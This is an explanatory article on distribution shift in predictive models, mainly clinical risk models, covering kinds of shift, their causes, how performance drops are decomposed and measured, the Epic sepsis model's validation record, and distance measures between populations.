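# Distribution shift between training and deployment populations: how robustness is measured and which methods help

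## What it means for two populations to differ

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's risk of dying within a month from their age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes they know, and other people then use it on new cases, often in another place or some years later. Distribution shift is any difference between the past and new cases in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them, and it often makes the model less accurate.

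The group that supplies the training data is the source population, and the group on which people use the model is the target population. Researchers rarely observe all of either population, so they work with cohorts, which are sets of people (or other cases) recorded at one place, in one period or in one study. The model takes inputs called covariates, written X, and predicts an outcome, written Y.

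Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average error on the training cases. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that this method assumes future cases come from the same population as the training cases. Testing on a randomly held-back part of the data does not check this assumption, because those cases come from the training population too. More data from the same source will not help either, because it carries the same bias.

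### Two ways to split a distribution

For a model's purposes, a population is a joint distribution P(X, Y): how often each combination of covariates and outcome occurs. It factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

In the first version, P(X) is how common each kind of patient is, and P(Y|X) is the risk of the outcome for that kind of patient, which is what a risk model estimates. In the second, P(Y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and P(X|Y) is how common each kind of patient is among people with the outcome and among people without it.

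Covariate shift means that P(X) differs between populations while P(Y|X) stays the same. The online tutorial *Covariate shift* constructs an example from real hospital records on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the source population, most patients reached intensive care after a long stay on a ward, while in the target population, most went there directly. The populations differ only in how common each delay before intensive care is, and the probability of sepsis at a given delay is the same in both.

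Conditional shift, often called concept shift, means that P(Y|X) differs, so patients with the same inputs have different risks in the two populations. Label shift means that P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common in one region than another but produces the same symptoms in both. Study design can also cause label shift, as when researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people to study a rare disease.

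Terminology varies considerably between papers. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, use "covariate shift" for any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "semantic shift" for a change in P(Y|X), including the appearance of entirely new classes.

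The two factorisations describe the same distribution, so a change in one piece usually shows up in others. Bayes' rule gives P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X). If prevalence rises and P(X|Y) stays the same, the risk at a given X generally rises too. Label shift therefore nearly always changes P(Y|X), but the change is unusually tractable because, for a yes/no outcome, the new prevalence determines all of it.

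### Three small populations

This invented example illustrates these definitions with a single covariate, severity. A model trained on Population A predicts a 10% risk for every mild case and a 50% risk for every severe case, and it makes the same predictions in any other population.

| Population | Share of severe cases | Risk if mild | Risk if severe | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 20% | 10% | 50% | 18% |
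| B | 60% | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 70% | 30% |

The prevalence in A is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, and the other two are calculated the same way. Moving from A to B is a covariate shift because there are more severe cases, but each kind of patient has the same risk. Prevalence nearly doubles, but this is not label shift because P(X|Y) also changes. Severe cases make up 56% of the people with the outcome in A and 88% in B.

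Moving from A to C is a conditional shift, because the mix of patients is unchanged and the risks are higher. It is also close to a label shift. If prevalence in A rose to 30% with P(X|Y) fixed, the risks would be about 18% and 66%, with 25% of cases severe. That population would be hard to distinguish from C in a small cohort.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a random case without it (ties count half). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For survival data, which record whether and when an event happens, the counterpart is the C-index.

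A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the people it gives a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, because the AUC, which measures discrimination, depends only on the order of the predictions. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration, and lower scores are better. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so a prediction of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't occur and 0.81 if it does.

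A case's importance weight is the ratio of its probability in the target population to its probability in the source population. Some training methods use these weights to make source data resemble the target. From A to B, a severe case has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a mild case has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. From A to C, weights based on severity alone all equal 1, because severity has the same distribution in both. The weight is undefined for any kind of case missing from the source. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men.

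### Why real shifts come mixed

Real populations seldom differ as neatly as A and B, partly because models never have every relevant covariate. Suppose that frailty also affects risk in the example, that it is unrelated to severity, and that nobody records it. Mild cases have a risk of 5% if the person is not frail and 30% if they are; for severe cases, the risks are 40% and 90%. If 20% of people are frail, the average risks for mild and severe cases are 10% and 50%, as in Population A. In Population C, 60% are frail, and the averages rise to 20% and 70%. No individual's risk has changed, but the risk at each level of severity has shifted because the model does not include frailty.

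If frailty also made severe disease more likely, P(X) would change as well. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) works out this general case, in which a hidden factor U influences both X and Y. The distributions of X and Y given U stay fixed, but a researcher observes an average over U. When the frequency of U changes between places, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once.

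They then looked for each change in eight real tabular datasets, on subjects such as hospital readmission, food stamps and hypertension. They measured the changes using mutual information, which here is how much knowing the group a case comes from (a US state, say) reduces uncertainty about its covariates or outcome. It is zero when the groups do not differ. It was above zero for all four changes in all eight datasets.

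The sizes of the estimates are less convincing. Seven of the eight estimates for P(Y|X) are near 2, but this quantity cannot exceed 1 for a yes/no outcome. Calculating it from each dataset's other three figures, using the chain rule of information, gives values of roughly 0.02 to 0.42. These are much smaller but all positive, so the finding that the shifts occur together still holds.

Images and tables seem to shift in different ways. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), shifts in computer vision mostly concern P(X) because people label pictures consistently, whereas missing variables and hidden common causes make changes in P(Y|X) common in tables.

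### Where shifts come from

The most familiar difference between populations is a change in the mix of patients. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis model because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* says the sudden change in patients may explain the excess alerts, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched.

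Selection and referral determine which members of a population enter the data. Wan and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that was developed in secondary care and had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care. Patients whom a doctor has referred are more likely to have the condition. Matching on recorded characteristics may not undo this selection. In the same group's sleep research, people from the general population were matched to sleep-clinic patients on every measured characteristic, but this did not give equivalent predictions because the records did not include everything that leads to a referral.

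The kind of shift that selection produces depends on how samples are selected. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that estimates tumour volume (Y) from a CT scan (X), where the image signal is the sum of the volume, the dose of contrast agent and noise. If staff discard scans because of how the image looks, selection depends on X alone and produces covariate shift. If patients who received a low dose are rarely included in the dataset, P(Y|X) changes. The dose then accounts for more of the signal in the training images, so the same signal in an ordinary patient indicates a larger tumour than the model predicts.

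Differences in equipment and recording habits change X without changing anyone's health. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used where patients report their own, less accurately.

Treatment policy can change what a covariate indicates. In a hypothetical case from Butler and colleagues, a model predicts severe dementia within two years, and one of its inputs is whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. The training clinic prescribes it only when symptoms are advanced, so the model learns to associate a prescription with imminent severe dementia. A second clinic prescribes it at the first signs, so the model predicts severe dementia far too early there. Care can also change suddenly within one place.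 *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of deaths from an infectious disease falling rapidly after an effective vaccine comes into use.

Finally, the definition of the outcome can change. The older Sepsis-2 criteria, as *Recent advances in the diagnosis and management of sepsis in pregnancy* explains, defined sepsis as an infection plus at least two signs of body-wide inflammation. In 2016, Sepsis-3 redefined it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. Zhang, Fang and Wang (2025), in *Accuracy of the Identification and Prognosis Prediction of SOFA-Based Sepsis-3*, applied both definitions to the same 481 emergency patients with infections, using the "severe sepsis" tier of the old criteria because they considered it the fairer comparison. Of these patients, 288 met the old criteria, 339 met the new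 ones, and 259 met both. The change in definition alone raised prevalence from 60% to 70% and changed the labels of 109 patients. A new definition can also lower the count. *Characteristics of Sepsis-2 septic shock patients* found that 233 of 1,198 patients with septic shock under Sepsis-2 did not have it under Sepsis-3.

In a larger comparison, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored one model on the same 198,494 hospital encounters against three sepsis definitions in current use. The sepsis rate was 2.9% and the AUC 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 1.2% and 0.94 under a definition based on a federal quality measure, and 2.0% and 0.85 under one for public-health surveillance. The AUC was highest under the quality-measure definition, even though the model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels.

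Even a single definition can be applied in different ways. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) dated the onset of sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition in three ways: from organ dysfunction, from suspected infection, or from whichever came first. The choice of dating rule changed the AUC by up to 6 percentage points, while the choice of model changed it by 1 to 5. Much of the difference between rules arose because the study excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission, so each rule excluded different people. Applying the strictest exclusion to all three rules narrowed the differences.

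### One pattern, several causes

These causes matter when choosing a remedy because different ones can produce the same change in the data. Suppose a hospital's records show 60% severe cases, where Population A had 20%. Its patients may be sicker, as in B, or they may be like those in A, and the hospital's equipment may be classing half of the mild cases as severe (20% plus half of 80%). Both explanations give the same covariate distribution and therefore the same importance weights. But if the equipment is responsible, people recorded as severe have a risk of about 23% instead of 50%. Reweighting the source data does not change the 50%, so the readings need to be corrected instead. Butler and colleagues open with a fictional example of this problem, in which users of a sepsis model try importance weighting, get little improvement, and later find that the two hospitals have different monitors.

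Records of outcomes would settle that case, but not every case. The higher risks in Population C could come from unrecorded frailty. If developers record frailty and include it among the covariates, the difference between A and C becomes a covariate shift. The higher risks could also arise because doctors in C do not use a preventive drug that is routine in A. A model for C then has to learn the risks of untreated patients, who may be rare in A's records. Or C may apply a broader definition of the disease, in which case developers can relabel A's old records under the new definition and refit the model without recruiting new patients. A dataset from C that holds only severity and outcome is equally consistent with all three explanations.

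## How population differences degrade a model's predictions

The model from Population A always predicts 10% for mild cases and 50% for severe ones. Suppose a group of cases has a true risk r and the model predicts f for all of them. Their average squared error is

r(1 − r) + (r − f)²

The first part comes from chance in the outcome, and only more information about each case can reduce it. The second part is the error in the prediction. In A the predictions equal the true risks, so the second part is zero. Mild cases score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and severe cases score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122.

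Population B has the same risks but 60% severe cases, so its score is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.186. In population C, the true risks are 20% for mild cases and 70% for severe cases. Mild cases score 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 and severe cases score 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. With 20% severe cases, the average is again 0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.186.

| Population | Mean prediction | Prevalence | Brier score | Brier score after retraining | AUC |
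|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 18% | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.72 |
| B | 34% | 34% | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.71 |
| C | 18% | 30% | 0.186 | 0.170 | 0.69 |

The score worsens by 0.064 in both B and C. In B the model is still calibrated, but more patients have a 50% risk, where the outcome is hardest to predict. Retraining on B's data would give the same two predictions, so only a new covariate could help. In C the model underpredicts by 12 points on average. Retraining would correct that and recover 0.016 of the 0.064. The other 0.048 would remain because most patients are mild cases, and their outcomes vary more by chance at a 20% risk than at 10%.

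Comparing the model with a simple baseline helps to tell the two situations apart. The baseline predicts the local prevalence for everyone and scores 0.148 in A, 0.224 in B and 0.210 in C. The model's score is 17% lower than the baseline's in A and B, but only 11% lower in C. Retraining in C would make it 19% lower.

### How the mix of patients moves the AUC

In A, 56% of people with the outcome are severe cases, compared with 12% of people without it. If we pick one person with the outcome and one without it, the model ranks them correctly 49% of the time and gives them the same prediction 46% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.72. In B, the shares are 88% and 45%, and the AUC is 0.71.

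For a calibrated model, the distribution of risk in the population determines the AUC completely. With two levels of risk, r₁ and r₀, a share s of cases at the higher level and prevalence π, the formula is

AUC = ½ + s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₀) / [2π(1 − π)]

The AUC hardly changes from A to B because s(1 − s) and π(1 − π) both happen to grow by about half. If 95% of cases were severe, nearly everyone would have the same risk. The model would then have few differences in risk to rank, and its AUC would be 0.54 even though every prediction would still be correct.

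Sensitivity and specificity also change. Suppose a hospital flags everyone with a prediction of 50%. Sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome who are flagged, rises from 56% in A to 88% in B. Specificity, the share of people without the outcome who are not flagged, falls from 88% to 55%.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) derives the general pattern for subgroups of a population. Under covariate shift, even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups, and adding group membership as an input is not expected to improve it. Under label shift, any model that uses only X has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, and therefore the same AUC. A stable AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model still works. For example, if prevalence in A rose to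 30% through pure label shift, the AUC would stay at 0.72 while the model underpredicted by 10 points.

### When covariate shift does harm

The model still works in B because it is right at each level of severity. A misspecified model, one too simple to fit the true relation between X and Y, is wrong at some levels, so its predictions can get worse when the population changes. The simplest example is a model that ignores severity and predicts 18% for everyone. It is right on average in A but 16 points too low in B, where it scores 0.250, compared with 0.224 for the best single prediction, 34%. A more common case is a straight line fitted to a curved relation. Ordinary training makes the line fit best where the source population has the most cases, and the target population's cases may lie elsewhere.

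Covariate shift also degrades predictions for types of cases that are rare or absent in the source data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, showed this with US census data and a random forest that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it only on people aged 25 or under, most of whom are in school and therefore easy to classify. Its accuracy was about 17 points lower in the general population than in this age group. Refitting on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%.

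In a second experiment, the training data included older people but over-represented young people. Accuracy dropped by about 7 points, and reweighting the data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. Reweighting could not have worked in the first experiment, which had no older people to give more weight to. The paper does not explain why the reweighted model beat the one refitted on all ages, so it is better to compare accuracies within each experiment than between them.

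### Splitting a drop into its parts

Cai and colleagues also developed DIStribution Shift DEcomposition (DISDE), which measures how much of a performance drop comes from a change in P(X) and how much from a change in P(Y|X). It changes one while holding the other fixed. P(Y|X) can only be compared at values of X that occur in both populations, so DISDE makes the comparison on a constructed "shared distribution", S. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the source and the target, the frequency of x in S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], which is large only when x is common in both populations.

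The procedure needs outcomes from both populations and has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to estimate, from the covariates alone, the probability that a case comes from the target.
2. Weight each source case by its probability of coming from the target, and each target case by its probability of coming from the source. (If the samples differ in size, a correction to the weights allows for it.) Both weighted samples now have the covariate distribution S.
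3. Calculate the model's average loss, such as its error rate or Brier score, on four samples: the source, the source weighted to S, the target weighted to S, and the target.
4. Subtract each loss from the next. The three differences add up to the total change in loss.

The first and last differences come from changes in P(X), because only the covariate distribution changes. The middle difference comes from a change in P(Y|X), because the covariates follow the same distribution, S, on both sides.

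For the shift from A to B, 36% of cases in S are severe, and the four Brier scores are 0.122, 0.148, 0.148 and 0.186. The second and third scores are equal, so DISDE attributes the whole drop in performance to P(X). For the shift from A to C, the covariate distributions are identical, so S is the same as A. The scores are 0.122, 0.122, 0.186 and 0.186. Only the second and third scores differ, so the whole drop comes from P(Y|X).

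Cai and colleagues suggest a remedy for each part. If the first difference is large, hard cases from the source are more common in the target, and reweighting may help. If the middle difference is large, they suggest adding covariates or collecting outcome data from the target. If the last is large, the model does badly on cases that are rare in the source, so developers should collect more of them.

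These are suggestions about where to look, and the size of a part is a poor guide to how much a remedy will help. In B the two P(X) parts add up to 0.064, but no remedy that uses severity alone can recover any of it. In C retraining recovers only a quarter of the P(Y|X) part. DISDE can also miss a conditional shift. Severe cases in C have the same average loss as in A, 0.25, although the model now underpredicts their risk by 20 percentage points. Their outcomes have become more predictable, which offsets the error.

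Relative regret measures the recoverable part more directly. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, defines it as the source model's loss in the target divided by the lowest loss that a model of the same type could reach there, minus 1. With the Brier score as the loss, relative regret is zero in B and 0.186/0.170 − 1 = 9% in C. Liu and colleagues found low relative regret on five popular benchmarks that train on the largest demographic group and test on the smallest. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore little evidence that a method can handle conditional shift.

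Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a shift whose cause they knew. They trained a model to predict employment using data from West Virginia, without education as an input, and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the lost accuracy to the change in P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two parts of the change in P(X). Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

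The division between the two P(X) parts is less informative. In the experiment that over-represented young people, the final difference was the largest, at 5.2 points, compared with 2.0 for the first. Reweighting worked well there, although a literal reading of those figures would suggest that new data were needed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

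DISDE can also use a neural network's learned features in place of X. Cai and colleagues used this to study DANN, a method that trains a network so that its features look alike in the source and the target. On satellite images, a network trained the ordinary way lost 7.4 points of accuracy, nearly all of it from changes in the distribution of the features. DANN cut the loss from those changes to 1.7 points, but the loss from changes in the relation between features and outcome rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the total barely changed.

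The method fails if the populations do not overlap at all. For example, if the source contains only men and the target only women, there is no data for estimating how the model would do on women in the source population or men in the target, so its performance on the same group cannot be compared across the two populations. S does not exist in this case, because p(x)q(x) is zero everywhere.

When the training and target populations overlap only partly, the P(Y|X) part covers only the shared cases. If the relation between X and Y has changed among cases that occur only in the target, DISDE includes their extra loss in the final difference, where it looks like an effect of P(X). Namkoong acknowledges in the lecture *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025) that it is hard to tell which cases are shared in high dimensions. DISDE also works only for losses that are averages over cases, so it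 can't be used with the AUC.

### Which part dominates in tabular data

Liu and colleagues used DISDE to build WhyShift, a benchmark of real shifts in tabular data. It covers three prediction tasks from the US census and two from traffic records. They trained 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations and calculated the decomposition for the best version of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They examined seven shifts closely. They created the last one artificially by resampling Californians so that the source was mostly young and the target mostly older.

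| Task | Source → target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
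| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Conditional shift accounts for most of the loss in all five moves between places, but for little of it in the one real shift over time. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target, across all the configurations. Source accuracy predicts target accuracy well in the two shifts where changes in P(X) account for most of the loss, and poorly in most of the others, so choosing the model that does best in the source is less reliable under conditional shift. The pattern is loose, since the taxi data have the largest conditional share but not the lowest R².

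Across a wider set of 169 source-target pairs, Liu and colleagues report that a change in P(Y|X) was the main cause of the drop in 80% of pairs in their introduction, but 87% in their results. They also give 169 both as the number of possible pairs in the seven settings and as the number that lost more than 8 points. Both descriptions of 169 cannot be right, because the New York pair lost only 6.4 points. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but either figure is a large majority.

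Moving a model from California to Puerto Rico shows how a missing covariate can produce conditional shift. Liu and colleagues searched for the groups whose chance of a high income differed most between the two places, given the same covariates, and found college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. They suspected that language explained the difference, because these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Adding English proficiency to the covariates cut the drop in performance from about 10 points to about 2. Adding it made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

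*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the 2025 revision of this work by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), extends the benchmark to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. In this larger test, conditional shift is still the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones. The same group ran both tests, so the second is not independent confirmation. The original benchmark also has no medical data, and the mix of shift types may be different in clinical settings.

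### The Epic sepsis model

Many causes can contribute to a single drop in performance, as a well-known failure of a medical prediction model shows. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis, reported an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

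Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a statement from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

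The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in sicker patients. A narrower spread of risk would also lower the AUC in such hospitals, as in the example with 95% severe cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of this first version ranges from 0.47 to 0.83 across published validations.

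Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first used the same coefficients everywhere, whereas hospitals train the second on their own records, as Dutta and colleagues explain. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. All four systems had tuned the new version locally, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of local data from that of a better model. The new version was also triggering alerts during the study, which may have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. This could have inflated the new version's measured accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after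 its introduction.

Even with local tuning, performance varied between sites. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score threshold that identified 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. The two hospitals that were purely specialist referral centres had the lowest AUCs, and they also had more sepsis and longer stays.

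The way researchers count predictions can affect a model's measured AUC as much as the population does. At Emory, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 when they counted each hospital encounter once, but 0.76 when they scored every 15-minute prediction separately on whether sepsis followed at any time in the stay. A published drop in AUC is hard to interpret unless both figures use the same unit of analysis and the same definition of the outcome.

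### How large drops usually are

Most medical models lose less performance than the Epic model did. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 studies of models for intensive care. Only 14 included external validation. They conclude that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in the new cohorts, especially for models trained at a single centre.

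Their table of results is more varied than that summary. Twelve studies have both an internal and an external AUC. The external AUC was lower in eight of them, by 0.01 to 0.13, and higher in three. In the remaining study, some external results were higher than the internal ones and others were lower. The largest rise was from 0.78 to 0.95. A wider spread of risk in the new cohort or weaknesses in the study's design can raise the AUC without any improvement in the model.

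Performance losses in radiology span a similar range. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six eligible studies, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. They also cite an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter had their AUC fall by at least 0.10.

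Suleman and colleagues emphasise losses of specificity of up to 24 percentage points, but that figure comes from one small study of neck fractures, in which specificity fell from 94% to 70% and sensitivity barely changed. In the other three studies that reported specificity, it fell by 1 point in one and rose by 2 to 4 points in the other two. The fracture study compared 50 people with fractures to 50 without, so the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from roughly 56% to 81%. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The patients in the external cohort were older trauma patients, and age-related changes in the spine may have made more unfractured necks look fractured. A change in the mix of patients could therefore explain much of the fall, as it does in Population B, where specificity drops by 33 points even though every prediction is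 still correct.

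## Measuring the distance between populations

A distance measure expresses as a single number how much a new population differs from the training population, which is useful to know before deploying a model there. Four measures are in common use, and each can compare the covariates alone or, if the target cohort includes outcomes, the covariates and outcomes together.

### Four common measures

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from population P to population Q asks how much more common each case is in P than in Q. It takes the logarithm of that ratio and averages it over the cases in P:

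KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(z) log [p(z) / q(z)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero for identical populations and has no upper limit. Suppose severity has two levels, with shares of 80% and 20% in population A and 40% and 60% in population B. Using severity alone and natural logarithms, the divergence from A to B is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) = 0.33. The divergence from B to A is different, at 0.38. Calculating KL divergence requires estimating how common every combination of covariates is, which gets harder with each added covariate. The divergence from A to B is also infinite if A contains any kind of case that never occurs in B.

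The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one population into the other, where effort is the share of cases moved multiplied by how far they move. If turning population A into population B means moving 40% of cases from mild to severe, and that step has length 1, the distance is 0.4. The measure works even when the populations do not overlap. But the distance depends on how the analyst scales different features against each other, such as how many years of age count as much as one extra tumour.

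Estimates of the Wasserstein distance are also much too high when there are many covariates, because even two samples from the same population then contain few close matches. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that this bias shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of cases and d the number of covariates. With 20 covariates, halving the bias takes about a million times as much data (2²⁰). To correct for the bias, they split each sample in half and subtract the squared distance between halves of the same sample from the squared distance between the populations. In their simulations, this correction stayed accurate with 70 covariates.

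Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares populations using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. MMD² is the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between a case from P and a case from Q. If the kernel is 1 for two cases of the same severity and 0 otherwise, these averages are the rates at which random pairs match, which are 68% within A, 52% within B, and 44% between A and B. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 0.88 = 0.32, and MMD is 0.57. MMD requires no density estimate and works even when the populations don't overlap, but it needs a suitable kernel. A very broad kernel treats all cases as alike and a very narrow one treats none as alike, and either can hide a real difference.

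The last measure is the AUC of a classifier that predicts which cohort a case came from. The analyst pools two cohorts, trains the classifier on part of the pool and tests it on the rest. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. The method works well with many covariates of different types, and the classifier's probabilities can also be used to compute importance weights, as in DISDE. However, a trivial difference can push the AUC to 1. For example, if one laboratory reports a result in different units, the classifier can identify every case from that laboratory, even though the units have no effect on anyone's risk.

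| Measure | A to B, severity only | A to B, with outcome | A to C, severity only | A to C, with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.12 |
| MMD | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Classifier AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

By all four measures, B is much further from A than C is, whether or not outcomes are included. Yet A's model is calibrated in B and underpredicts risk in C by 12 points on average. The reason can be seen in the joint KL divergence, which is the sum of the divergence between the covariate distributions and the average divergence between the outcome distributions at each level of the covariates. These two terms are 0.33 and 0 from A to B, and 0 and 0.05 from A to C. If a model predicts the right risk for every kind of patient in the source population, only a difference in the second term can make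 it miscalibrated in another population.

Distances based on a model's predictions measure the two terms separately. Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018), in *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*, propose two, which both require outcomes from the target population. Covariate stability takes people with the same outcome and measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of their predictions in the two populations. Predictive stability takes people with the same prediction and compares how often they have the outcome. From A to B, covariate stability is 0.33 and predictive stability is zero. From A to C, covariate stability is below 0.1, but the outcome rate rises by 10 percentage points for people with a 10% prediction and by 20 for people with a 50% prediction.

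Miller and colleagues applied these measures to models that predict a blood test result indicating heart damage in emergency patients. They compared people who had made more than eight hospital visits in the past year with people who had made fewer. Covariates were much less stable for models based on past diagnoses and drugs than for models based on electrocardiograms, and the record-based model trained on infrequent visitors did clearly worse among frequent ones. This is probably because medical records partly reflect how often people seek care. Predictive stability was similar for both kinds of model, with average differences of about 0.05 to 0.08.

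### Conditional shift without overlap

DISDE measures conditional shift only among kinds of cases that occur in both populations. Chen and Xia show that when some kinds occur in only one, the usual definition of conditional shift has no definite value, because the source data are consistent with any risk at all for patients unlike those they contain. They instead compare each source case with the target cases nearest to it:

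1. Find the cheapest plan for moving the source's covariate distribution onto the target's, as for the Wasserstein distance, with a small penalty that favours spreading each case over several destinations. The penalty ensures that only one plan is best. The plan's total cost, penalty included, is the measure of covariate shift.
2. For every pair of cases that the plan links, calculate the Wasserstein distance between their outcome distributions. For a yes/no outcome, this is the difference in risk.
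3. Average these distances, giving each pair a weight equal to the share of cases that the plan moves between them.

From A to C, the plan leaves every case where it is (if the penalty is negligible), and the conditional shift is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. When the covariate distributions match, the new definition agrees with the usual one. From A to B, the plan links 40% of cases, which are mild in A, to severe cases in B whose risk is 40 percentage points higher. The conditional shift is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, although the risk at each level of severity is the same in both populations. The new quantity therefore includes some of the effect of a covariate shift whenever risk differs between the covariate values that the plan links.

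Estimates of this distance from data can be too high because each patient has one recorded outcome rather than a known risk. The estimator compares the outcomes of linked patients, which can differ by chance even if their risks are equal. Two samples from A would give an estimate of about 0.24, although the true distance is zero, and A and C would give 0.31. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is never negative and that the outcome's unpredictability limits its size. The bias disappears when the covariates fully determine the outcome, but few medical outcomes are that predictable.

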